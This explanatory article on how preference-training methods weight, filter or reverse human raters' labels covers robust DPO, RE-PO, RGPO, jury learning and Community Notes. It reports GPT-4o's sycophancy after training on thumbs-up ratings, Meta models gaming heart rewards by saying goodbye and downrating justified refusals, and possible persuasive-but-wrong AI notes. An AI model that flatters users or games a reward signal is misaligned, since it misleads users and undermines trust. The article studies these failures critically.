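Gao and colleagues tested two general precautions, and neither helped. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't reduce the damage and sometimes added to it. Randomly switching off more of the network during training, a standard guard against memorising errors, made results significantly worse.

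Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects the loss instead. If the developer knows the share ε of reversed labels, the corrected loss for each label is

[ (1 − ε) · L(label as given) − ε · L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random reversals, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. If ε, the assumed share of reversed labels, is 20%, the loss for each label as given is weighted by 1.33 and the loss for its reverse by −0.33. Every rater gets the same correction, so the method doesn't single out dissenters or identify unreliable raters.

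In tests by Cao and colleagues, robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO on one model (28.1% against 28.5%) and worse on another (37.3% against 40.8%). This is weak evidence against robust DPO, because the researchers were testing a rival to their own method and nobody knew the true share of reversed labels in the data. It does show that correcting for random errors may achieve little when the developer has to guess how many there are.

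### RE-PO

RE-PO estimates the probability that each label is correct while the model trains. Cao and colleagues tested it on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with four training methods: DPO and its variants IPO, SimPO and CPO. For the main experiment, they added no noise and used two existing datasets in which reward models, not people, had chosen the better answers. They treated all the labels as coming from one rater.

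The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges each answer against a reference answer. The table gives win rates corrected for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Label smoothing, a much simpler alternative, treats every label as equally and slightly uncertain.

| Training method | Mistral: ordinary | Mistral: smoothing | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama: ordinary | Llama: smoothing | Llama: RE-PO |
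|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat ordinary training in all eight comparisons, both with and without the length correction. The largest gain was 7.0 points and the average was 3.4. Label smoothing did better than RE-PO for SimPO on Llama and for CPO on Mistral.

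The 7.0-point gain for DPO on Mistral depends on RE-PO's starting assumption that labels are 90% reliable. With a starting value of 55%, 75% or 99%, the gain was between 2.4 and 2.9 points. Because the main experiment used the value that scored best on the same benchmark, 7.0 points is probably an optimistic estimate of what another developer would get.

The labels that RE-PO rated least likely to be correct included some plain mistakes that didn't involve moral views. One prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 to classify a text about a film. Both answers gave the right number, but the one marked as better then added a series of made-up questions and answered several of them wrongly. RE-PO gave that label a 3.7% chance of being correct.

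MultiPref, which has 227 identified human raters, is a more relevant test. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate there from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama, and the gains were similar with a different language model as judge. But Cao and colleagues compared it only with ordinary DPO, not with RE-PO run on MultiPref with all the labels assigned to one rater, the setup they used in their main experiment. The single-rater setup had already produced gains elsewhere, so the MultiPref result doesn't show that knowing who gave each label helped.

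It also doesn't show what kind of rater received less weight. Cao and colleagues call the low-scoring raters noisy and describe their labels as "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". That description would also fit raters who sincerely hold minority views.

### RGPO

RGPO, which estimates reliability from the votes before training, had more mixed results. Huang and colleagues used only the helpfulness labels from 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref and 11,824 in a part of HelpSteer2 selected for disagreement. They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, SimPO and IPO, and compared RGPO with an unweighted vote. Language models judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder user requests.

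RGPO scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons, and the researchers marked 15 of the gains as statistically significant. Ten of those 15 came from SimPO, whose average gain was 8.3 points, compared with 1.4 for DPO and 0.9 for IPO.

Some of the large SimPO gains are partial recoveries from a baseline that made the model worse. Before any preference training, Llama's AlpacaEval win rate without the length correction was 31.6%. SimPO on the HelpSteer2 labels cut it to 12.3%, and adding RGPO brought it back up to 25.6%. DPO on the same labels also left Llama slightly below its starting point, with or without RGPO, so on this measure skipping the training would have been better than using either set of weights.

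Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts of RGPO separately, using DPO on Llama and MultiPref. Reweighting pairs by consensus alone gave 35.8%, almost the same as ordinary DPO's 35.6%. Estimating rater reliability alone gave 37.5%, and doing both gave 38.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from estimating reliability, which changes the inferred answers and drops more pairs as ties. The experiment doesn't separate those two effects.

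Reducing the weight of contested pairs further didn't help. RGPO normally gives a three-to-two vote more than half the weight of a unanimous one. When the researchers used the raw consensus score, which cuts such a pair's weight to about 3%, the result fell back to 35.5%. They suspect that the smaller weights made training too weak overall, so the drop isn't clear evidence that contested pairs contain useful information.

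### Dropping close pairs, or collecting more labels

A developer can also drop doubtful pairs without scoring any raters. In MultiPref, raters recorded their confidence in each label. Removing the least confident labels raised ordinary DPO's Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain, but slightly lowered its uncorrected AlpacaEval score.

Other filters use the reward model's own scores. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats the score difference between two answers as a sign of label quality and adjusts training accordingly. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead deletes the pairs with small differences. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's public data for helpfulness and harmlessness, ranked the pairs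 by score difference, kept the top part and trained a second reward model on it. As a control, they kept random subsets of the same sizes.

GPT-4 then compared the resulting language models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Keeping 60% of pairs raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 80.1% to 89.8%. For Mistral-7B, keeping half raised it from 64.3% to 75.0%. These are the best results among several proportions, so they are biased upward. The best random subset for Mistral scored 68.8%, 4.5 points above the full dataset, although deleting pairs at random has no obvious reason to help. Only the filter's lead of about 6 points over that random subset is good evidence that the filter works.

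Performance fell when filtering kept less than about half of the data. Lin and colleagues think the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference from pairs that were all easy.

This filter targets different labels than RE-PO does. It uses only the size of the score difference, so it keeps a lone dissenter's label that contradicts the model on an easy pair, which RE-PO treats as unreliable. It removes pairs with nearly equal scores. Some of these are pairs nobody cares much about, but others are evenly balanced disputes in which half the raters hold one moral view and half hold another.

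Collecting more labels would distinguish these cases better than deleting pairs. Lin and colleagues rejected the idea as too expensive. They calculated that estimating the split on a contested pair to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on how contested the pair is and how much confidence the developer wants. That is impractical for a dataset of 160,000 pairs, but 200 moral questions would need at most 19,400 labels, which many developers could collect.

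Another approach is to account for whether raters were in a position to judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how well a rater's answer is likely to match her true preference, given what she knows. In a setting where raters were prone to error, this produced preference models that gave more weight to factual accuracy. Factual accuracy is a good test because it doesn't depend on which raters agree with one another.

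### Reversing a rater's labels

Some methods go further and reverse some raters' labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value that works like the rationality parameter β described earlier, except that it can be negative. When it is negative, the method treats the rater's choice as a vote for the other answer. The experiments used simulated raters and simulated robots, not language models.

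In the simplest test, four raters each labelled 256 pairs, with no pair in common. With three reliable raters and one adversary who systematically preferred the worse option, the method found the right scoring in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it failed in all 200, because it learned the adversaries' scoring and treated the reliable rater's labels as reversed. As with Dawid and Skene's method, the labels alone can't rule out the reversed solution, so the method has to rely on the majority being reliable.

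The method also has to start from equal scores. When training began with large random score differences, it found the right answer in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, because raters gained trust if they happened to agree with the random starting scores.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots on such labels. In one task, the robot had to sweep an object into a hole. When one of the four raters was an adversary, the success rate was near zero with equal weighting, about 85% with signed trust, and roughly half that with a method that filters individual labels. When that rater answered at random instead, the methods differed much less.

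In a simulated walking task, a consistent adversary was more useful than a random rater. With 500 comparisons from two reliable raters, two random raters and one adversary, the walker scored 533. It scored 263 when a third random rater replaced the adversary.

This efficiency is alarming for moral labels. A consistent adversary in these simulations is someone whose preferences are the reverse of the majority's. Suppose a developer collects labels only on disputed moral questions, where a sincere minority usually chooses the opposite answer. The method would give the minority negative trust, and each further label from them would push the model towards the majority's view. A floor of zero on trust, as in the model of Aczel and colleagues, would prevent this, but it would also discard the information in saboteurs' labels.

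In a mixed dataset, the method would still give some positive trust to a minority that agrees with the majority on most questions. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that future work let trust vary with context, which would help with a rater who knows medicine but not law. It would also let the method keep the minority's labels where it agrees with the majority and reverse them where it disagrees.

### Raising the weight of groups

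Jury learning lets the person deploying the system set the weights. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual in a dataset of toxicity ratings would rate a new comment. A moderator then chooses a jury by allocating seats, for example half to women and a quarter to Black raters. The system draws people who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this many times and takes the median of the averages as the verdict. The moderator can also vary the jury by topic, for example by giving religious raters more seats when a comment is about religion.

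Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries that had, on average, 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. Jury learning predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels.

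The lower error shows that the model represented the chosen jurors better, but not that the 14% of verdicts that changed were improvements. That depends on whether the moderators chose the right jury. When individuals were modelled, the error in predicting the pooled rating also fell, from 0.41 to 0.27.

However, extra seats don't add people, so, as with large survey weights, the verdict can depend heavily on how well the model has learned a few individuals' views.

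MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a rule to set the weights. It groups raters by their labels, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' scores. Group robust preference optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed the same year, starts with groups the developer already knows. It uses a form of DPO and keeps shifting weight towards the group the model currently fits worst.

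Suppose 70% of labels come from a majority that picks A over B 90% of the time, and 30% come from a minority that picks A 10% of the time. If every label counts equally, the model learns to give A a probability of 66%. The average loss is then 0.48 on the majority's labels and 1.01 on the minority's. The method multiplies each group's weight by e raised to a small multiple of its loss, then rescales the weights. With a multiple of 0.5, the minority's share of the weight rises from 30% to 36% in one step. The weights keep shifting until the model gives A a probability of 50%. Both losses are then 0.69, which is 0.32 lower than before for the minority and 0.21 higher for the majority.

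Both papers reported better results for the groups that ordinary training served worst, and MaxMin-RLHF reported no loss for the majority. That is possible when one answer can please everyone, such as when one group wants brevity and the other a friendly tone. When the groups want opposite answers to the same question, as in the example, improving the results for one group has to make them worse for the other.

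Developers can see this trade-off if they keep several reward models after training. In the jury of reward models that Freedman tested, each simulated rater has a reward model built from a small set of shared components, so adding a new person requires only a few new coefficients. When public values change, the developer collects a new batch of labels, fits coefficients for the new raters and leaves the shared components unchanged.

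Freedman simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries by giving them different weights on values such as care, equality and authority. If an answer gained one unit of equality and lost one unit of authority, a typical sixteenth-century traditionalist in the simulation would score the change at −2.2 and a typical reformer of the time at −0.9, so a jury from that century would reject it. A twentieth-century jury would divide evenly, with traditionalists at −1.0 and liberals at 0.8. Progressives, who make up 70% of the twenty-first-century raters, would score it at 1.6. The outcome depends on who is on the jury, and Freedman finds that the voting rule can also change it substantially. But the groups' values were inputs to the simulation, so it can't show how well such a jury would represent real people.

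### The same dissenting labels under both approaches

The example above can also show how far the two approaches diverge. Suppose the majority and minority agree on most other questions, so a reliability method scores the minority at 66% and the majority at 90%, as in the earlier statistical example.

| Rule | Weight of a minority label, if a majority label counts as 1 | Probability the model learns for A |
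|---|---|---|
| Reliability weights and one inferred answer | 0.3 | nearly 100% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 66% |
| Lowest loss for the worst-off group | 2.3 | 50% |

The same minority label counts almost eight times as much under the last rule as under the first. The first rule assumes that a disagreement means someone is wrong, while the last assumes that each group has a preference worth serving.

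If the minority instead consists of raters who toss coins, reliability weights work well because the coin-tossers lose nearly all their influence. The worst-off rule does badly because the coin-tossers' loss is lowest when the model gives every answer a probability of 50%. Any other prediction would make them worse off, so under this rule the model learns nothing from the other 70% of labels.

A partial remedy is to measure how much larger the model's error is on each group's labels than the error of a model fitted to that group alone. Even the best model can't predict coin tosses, so this difference is small for a careless group. In this example, A's probability rises from 50% to about 72% when the second group tosses coins and stays at 50% when that group is a sincere minority. But the developer has to know how predictable each group's labels are, which requires repeated labels or many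 raters per pair.

These experiments can't show which approach is better, because they mainly compare each method with equal weighting or with other methods of the same kind. A fair test would run both approaches on the same preference pairs, with a sincere minority and some deliberately careless raters in the pool. Researchers could hold back some of the minority's labels and measure how well each trained model predicts them. They would also need to check whether each model still learned from the majority.

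### What a benchmark score can show

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are reasonable tests of whether a method can handle careless labels on ordinary requests. If random errors in the labels had made a model less coherent or less responsive, a capable judge would probably score its answers lower. But each benchmark relies on one verdict per answer from a single language model, whose verdicts presumably follow common opinion.

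Such a judge might reward the loss of a minority view. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's prompts raise moral disputes on which people split 70 to 30, and the judge always prefers the majority's answer. A model that reflected the split would give that answer 70% of the time. If reweighting made it give the majority's answer every time, its score would rise by 30 points on those prompts and 1.5 points overall, which is about the same as RGPO's average gain with DPO. RGPO's gains may have had nothing to do with moral disputes, especially as its training labels were about helpfulness, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

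Changing the judge is only a limited check. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref test with a second language model as judge and showed that the gains did not depend on one model's quirks, but two judges trained on similar text could still favor the same kinds of answers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the problem is built into the design, because they used the same reward model to define the right answers and to score the results. Any label that differed from that model's labels therefore counted as an error.

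Jury learning's test is more informative about minorities because it compares predictions with the ratings of particular people. But a model would also do well on this test if it accurately predicted a careless juror's ratings. Asking jurors to rate the same items again would show which of their judgments are consistent, and so which ones the model ought to match.

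## Reports from deployed systems

Benchmarks and simulations leave out much of what happens when people rate real products. Users may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, contractors may let a chatbot do their rating, and campaigners may vote as a bloc. Evidence about these problems comes mainly from company post-mortems, journalists and public rating data. These sources can show that something went wrong, but they seldom include the comparison needed to isolate the cause.

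### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

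A new signal can have this effect even if the developer doesn't change the old one's weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and users' ratings have a weight of w, the frank answer leads by 1 − 2w overall. The lead shrinks to 0.6 when w is 0.2, and the flattering answer wins when w is above 0.5.

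The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose the frank answer starts with a lead of 1.0 and two changes each cut that lead by 0.6. The frank answer would still lead by 0.4 after either change alone but trail by 0.2 after both, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

Thumbs ratings are plentiful and cost a developer almost nothing. When a user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises her business plan, the click is good evidence that the answer pleased her but weaker evidence that the plan deserved the praise. Many users presumably favor praise in this way, so collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. Users also choose when to rate, so those who rate most often have the most influence.

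Before its release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI sided with the users and later described this as "the wrong call".

The trial was not an independent check, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just used in training. A model that has learned to please the users who leave ratings is likely to do well on this measure whether or not its answers have improved.

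This release alone doesn't show that a few experts should always outweigh thousands of users. It attracted attention because the testers' doubts proved justified, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the fuller account, it committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, giving hands-on testing more weight, and blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. Long-term satisfaction may be a better signal, but it still measures approval, and some people might enjoy flattery for months.

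OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of its reward signals or the results of training the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy that feedback caused.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta varied the weight on a similar signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can put on a reply. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to train three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

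| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often put a heart on a friendly farewell, so the models learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

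The 28% increase is small in absolute terms. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Hearts were most common in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing. People who use the chatbot for company would therefore have an outsized influence on its tone for everyone, including people who want help with tax forms.

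The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom react to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety signal to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts. This bias is more worrying than cheerfulness for moral questions, because the user rating the refusal is the one who wanted the harmful answer.

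Meta's experiment is better causal evidence than OpenAI's post-mortem because only one weight changed. However, it involved a different company's model and a different button, and the helpfulness scores came from Meta's own reward model.

### Paid contractors

OpenAI now also pays people to help make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reports that hundreds of contractors read real conversations, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several possible replies according to written guides. The contractors mostly apply OpenAI's standards to more conversations, so OpenAI can reasonably weight their ratings by how well they follow its guides, provided that they judge the replies themselves.

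Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described internal documents and interviews with three people who worked on OpenAI projects. According to one document, projects could include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three people said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, and one contractor admitted using it. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors for this work, told Cox that it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

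Weighting raters by how often they agree with each other could make this problem worse. For example, ten raters might each be right 80% of the time, with two of them copying their answers from the same chatbot. Two honest raters would agree on 68% of items, but the two copiers would always agree. A copier's average agreement with the other nine would therefore be 72%, compared with 68% for an honest rater, so the copiers would get extra influence although together they supply only one opinion. Gold questions might not expose the copiers either, if the chatbot can answer them correctly.

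The contractors who check other contractors' work are not allowed to use AI detectors, which an internal document calls unreliable. They look instead for an overall pattern in a person's writing and speed. This is sensible, but even careful reviewers could remove many innocent people. Cox's reports contain no measured rates, but as an invented example, suppose 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the rest. The reviewers would flag 400 people who used AI and 475 who didn't. If some honest raters write like a chatbot, perhaps because they learned formal English as a second language, removing them would also make the pool of raters less varied.

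A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. In a pool of 300 equally active raters, one who reverses every label weakens the average training signal by about 0.7%, and one who answers at random weakens it by half as much. But a few raters often produce most of the data. If one of the 20 or so people who produced 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data had reversed every label, the signal would have been about 8% weaker.

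Cox relies on a few anonymous people and some leaked documents. These are good evidence that AI-written ratings and deliberate sabotage occur, but not of how common they are, how many bad labels reached a model, or whether any model became worse. Anonymous contractors may also have grievances, and people who rate carefully have less to tell a reporter.

Survey evidence suggests why some raters might cut corners. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the labour union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Of those given an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87%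 said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

The union campaigns for these workers, and 160 respondents may not be typical of the industry. The survey also covered other data work, such as rating search results, and did not measure label accuracy. But if poor training affects most of a workforce, reducing the weight of its worst raters won't achieve much, because raters who are all rushed or poorly trained may share the same errors, such as favouring whichever answer looks more polished. Unlike reweighting, longer time limits and better training would address the cause.

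### How Community Notes combines opposing viewpoints

Community Notes, a programme run by X (formerly Twitter), relies on disagreement among its raters. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to *Community Notes by X*, a rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. X publishes both the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can check the weighting, which they can't do for ChatGPT.

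The algorithm looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula, which predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + a + b + f·g.

μ is a baseline for all ratings, a is how generous the rater is, and b is the note's helpfulness score. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. It multiplies the rater's position f by the note's position g on the same scale, so it is positive when both lean the same way. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small.

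For example, the same 100 people rate two notes. Eighty have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have −1. The baseline is 0.5, everyone is equally generous (a = 0), and the example ignores the small effect of the penalty.

| Note | Average rating from the 80 | Average rating from the 20 | Plain average | Lean g | Score b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Liked by both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

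Both notes have the same plain average. The formula attributes all of the first note's popularity to its lean, so that note scores 0, while the second still scores 0.3. X displays only notes that score high enough.

In this example, the score is the average of the two sides' averages, minus the baseline. Each side gets half the weight, so each of the twenty counts four times as much as each of the eighty. The extra weight corrects for a lopsided pool, not for differences in reliability. It works like a survey weight, except that the target is an even split between viewpoints instead of each side's share of the population.

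An accurate note that one side refuses to accept would also score 0, so the score measures acceptance across viewpoints, not truth. The standard model also has only one scale of viewpoints. If a religious minority objects to a note for reasons unrelated to the main political divide, the formula has no term for the objection and treats it largely as noise.

Organised groups also try to influence the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had already reached "helpful" status but lost it after about a day. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other such requests from that channel and one other. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but the note might have lost its status anyway as more people rated it.

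### Weighting note raters by quality

The formula removes the effects of each rater's generosity and viewpoint, then counts what is left of every rating equally, even if the rater clicks at random. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose multiplying b in the formula by a quality sensitivity ρ for each rater. A rater with a ρ of 1 has the usual influence on the scores, and a rater with a ρ of 0 has none.

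The method estimates ρ by checking how closely a rater's leftover ratings follow the scores of the notes she rated. If her leftover rating rises by 0.1 whenever a note's score is 0.1 higher, her ρ is 1. If the two are unrelated, it is close to 0 once she has rated enough notes. New raters start at 1. The method then recalculates each note's score, apart from the penalty, as

b = (sum of ρ × leftover rating) / (sum of ρ²),

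and repeats the two steps. For example, if three raters with a ρ of 1.2 have leftover ratings of 0.3, and two with a ρ of 0.5 have leftover ratings of −0.2, the note's score is 0.18. With equal weights it would be 0.10.

Statisticians often give more weight to people whose answers a model predicts accurately. Goyal and colleagues also explain why this simpler method fails on X. It would favour committed partisans, who reliably vote for their own side, over moderates, whose votes are harder to predict, so predictability alone is a poor reason to trust a political rater.

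They tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. It assigned moderate weights. The median rater's weight stayed at about 1, and a rater at the first percentile got 0.48. Estimates of quality sensitivity were fairly stable among active raters. When they split each person's ratings into two random halves, the two halves' estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.41 for raters overall.

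The new version needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy, measured as closeness to the score that the same version assigned a few days later, when more ratings had come in. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do well on this test by settling quickly on a wrong answer, so they also simulated ratings for notes whose true quality they knew. When 30% of the simulated raters were bad, the new version's scores had about a quarter less error than the standard version's. The bad raters voted by ideology, at random or always the same way, so the simulation did not include careful people with an unusual view.

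In another test, the researchers added coordinated attacks to the real data. Groups of 10 to 80 people from one side gave the lowest rating to good notes that leaned the other way. The attacks moved the notes' scores 8–39% less than they did under the standard model. The researchers point out that an attacker could still build up a good record by rating honestly and then use it against a few chosen notes.

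The argument for unequal weights is that Community Notes gathers information and is not an election. This gives raters what Coyne calls the evidence role. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, describe raters as the ultimate arbiters of what people see and say that trust in the system depends on them. That description is closer to the authority role, which calls for equal votes. X would need to decide which description is right before it could justify adopting the new weights.

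The other worry is that the method rewards conformity, because it measures each rater against scores that the raters themselves produced. Goyal and colleagues reply that the viewpoint term absorbs ideological disagreement before the method estimates ρ. The data supports this for the main political divide, since average quality sensitivity was almost the same on the two sides (0.98 and 1.01) and only slightly lower among people with stronger views.

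The reply doesn't cover disagreement outside that divide. A careful rater's leftover ratings might follow the consensus exactly on 70% of notes and run exactly opposite to it on the other 30%, for moral reasons unrelated to left and right. If scores are equally spread out on both sets of notes and she has rated a great many, her ρ will be about 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. That is below the first percentile and close to the method's average of 0.48 for 1,000 simulated bad raters. Her stable record would not help, since a sincere minority view is also stable.

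Goyal and colleagues expect that an expert who spots a flaw others miss will regain influence when later ratings prove her right. This could happen with a factual error that eventually becomes public, but later events may never settle a moral question. Adding a second scale of viewpoints might help. The researchers found similar gains in efficiency with two scales, but did not test whether a second scale protected small minorities.

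### Training models on Community Notes ratings

AI systems already write some Community Notes on X. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street, counted 27 AI accounts on the programme in data from September 2025 to March 2026. R Street's summary, *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform*, reports that they wrote 7.4% of notes but 13.9% of those that X displayed, so an AI note was about twice as likely to appear as a human one. This shows that AI notes can win approval from human raters with different views, but it doesn't show that training on ratings made them better. The AI accounts may also have chosen easier posts.

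Li and colleagues propose training on the ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a new note. The developer would apply the Community Notes formula to these predictions and train the language model to write notes with a high predicted score b. A note that one side liked and the other disliked would receive little reward, whereas a reward model trained on pooled ratings might score it highly if most of the ratings came from the side that liked it.

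They did not train a model this way, and they expect two problems. A model might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes that raters of every viewpoint find helpful, or it might settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To counter the blandness, they suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach. X has since moved in this direction. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman of X, one of Li's co-authors, describing a new feature as a way for models to learn continuously from community feedback.

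Balancing viewpoints might not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy. The formula removes preferences that divide raters, but people on both sides may like being told they are right. It also works only when many people rate the same note, and ChatGPT's users mostly rate replies that nobody else sees. A developer could show a sample of those replies to raters with different views, who would have no personal stake in the conversation and might notice the flattery.
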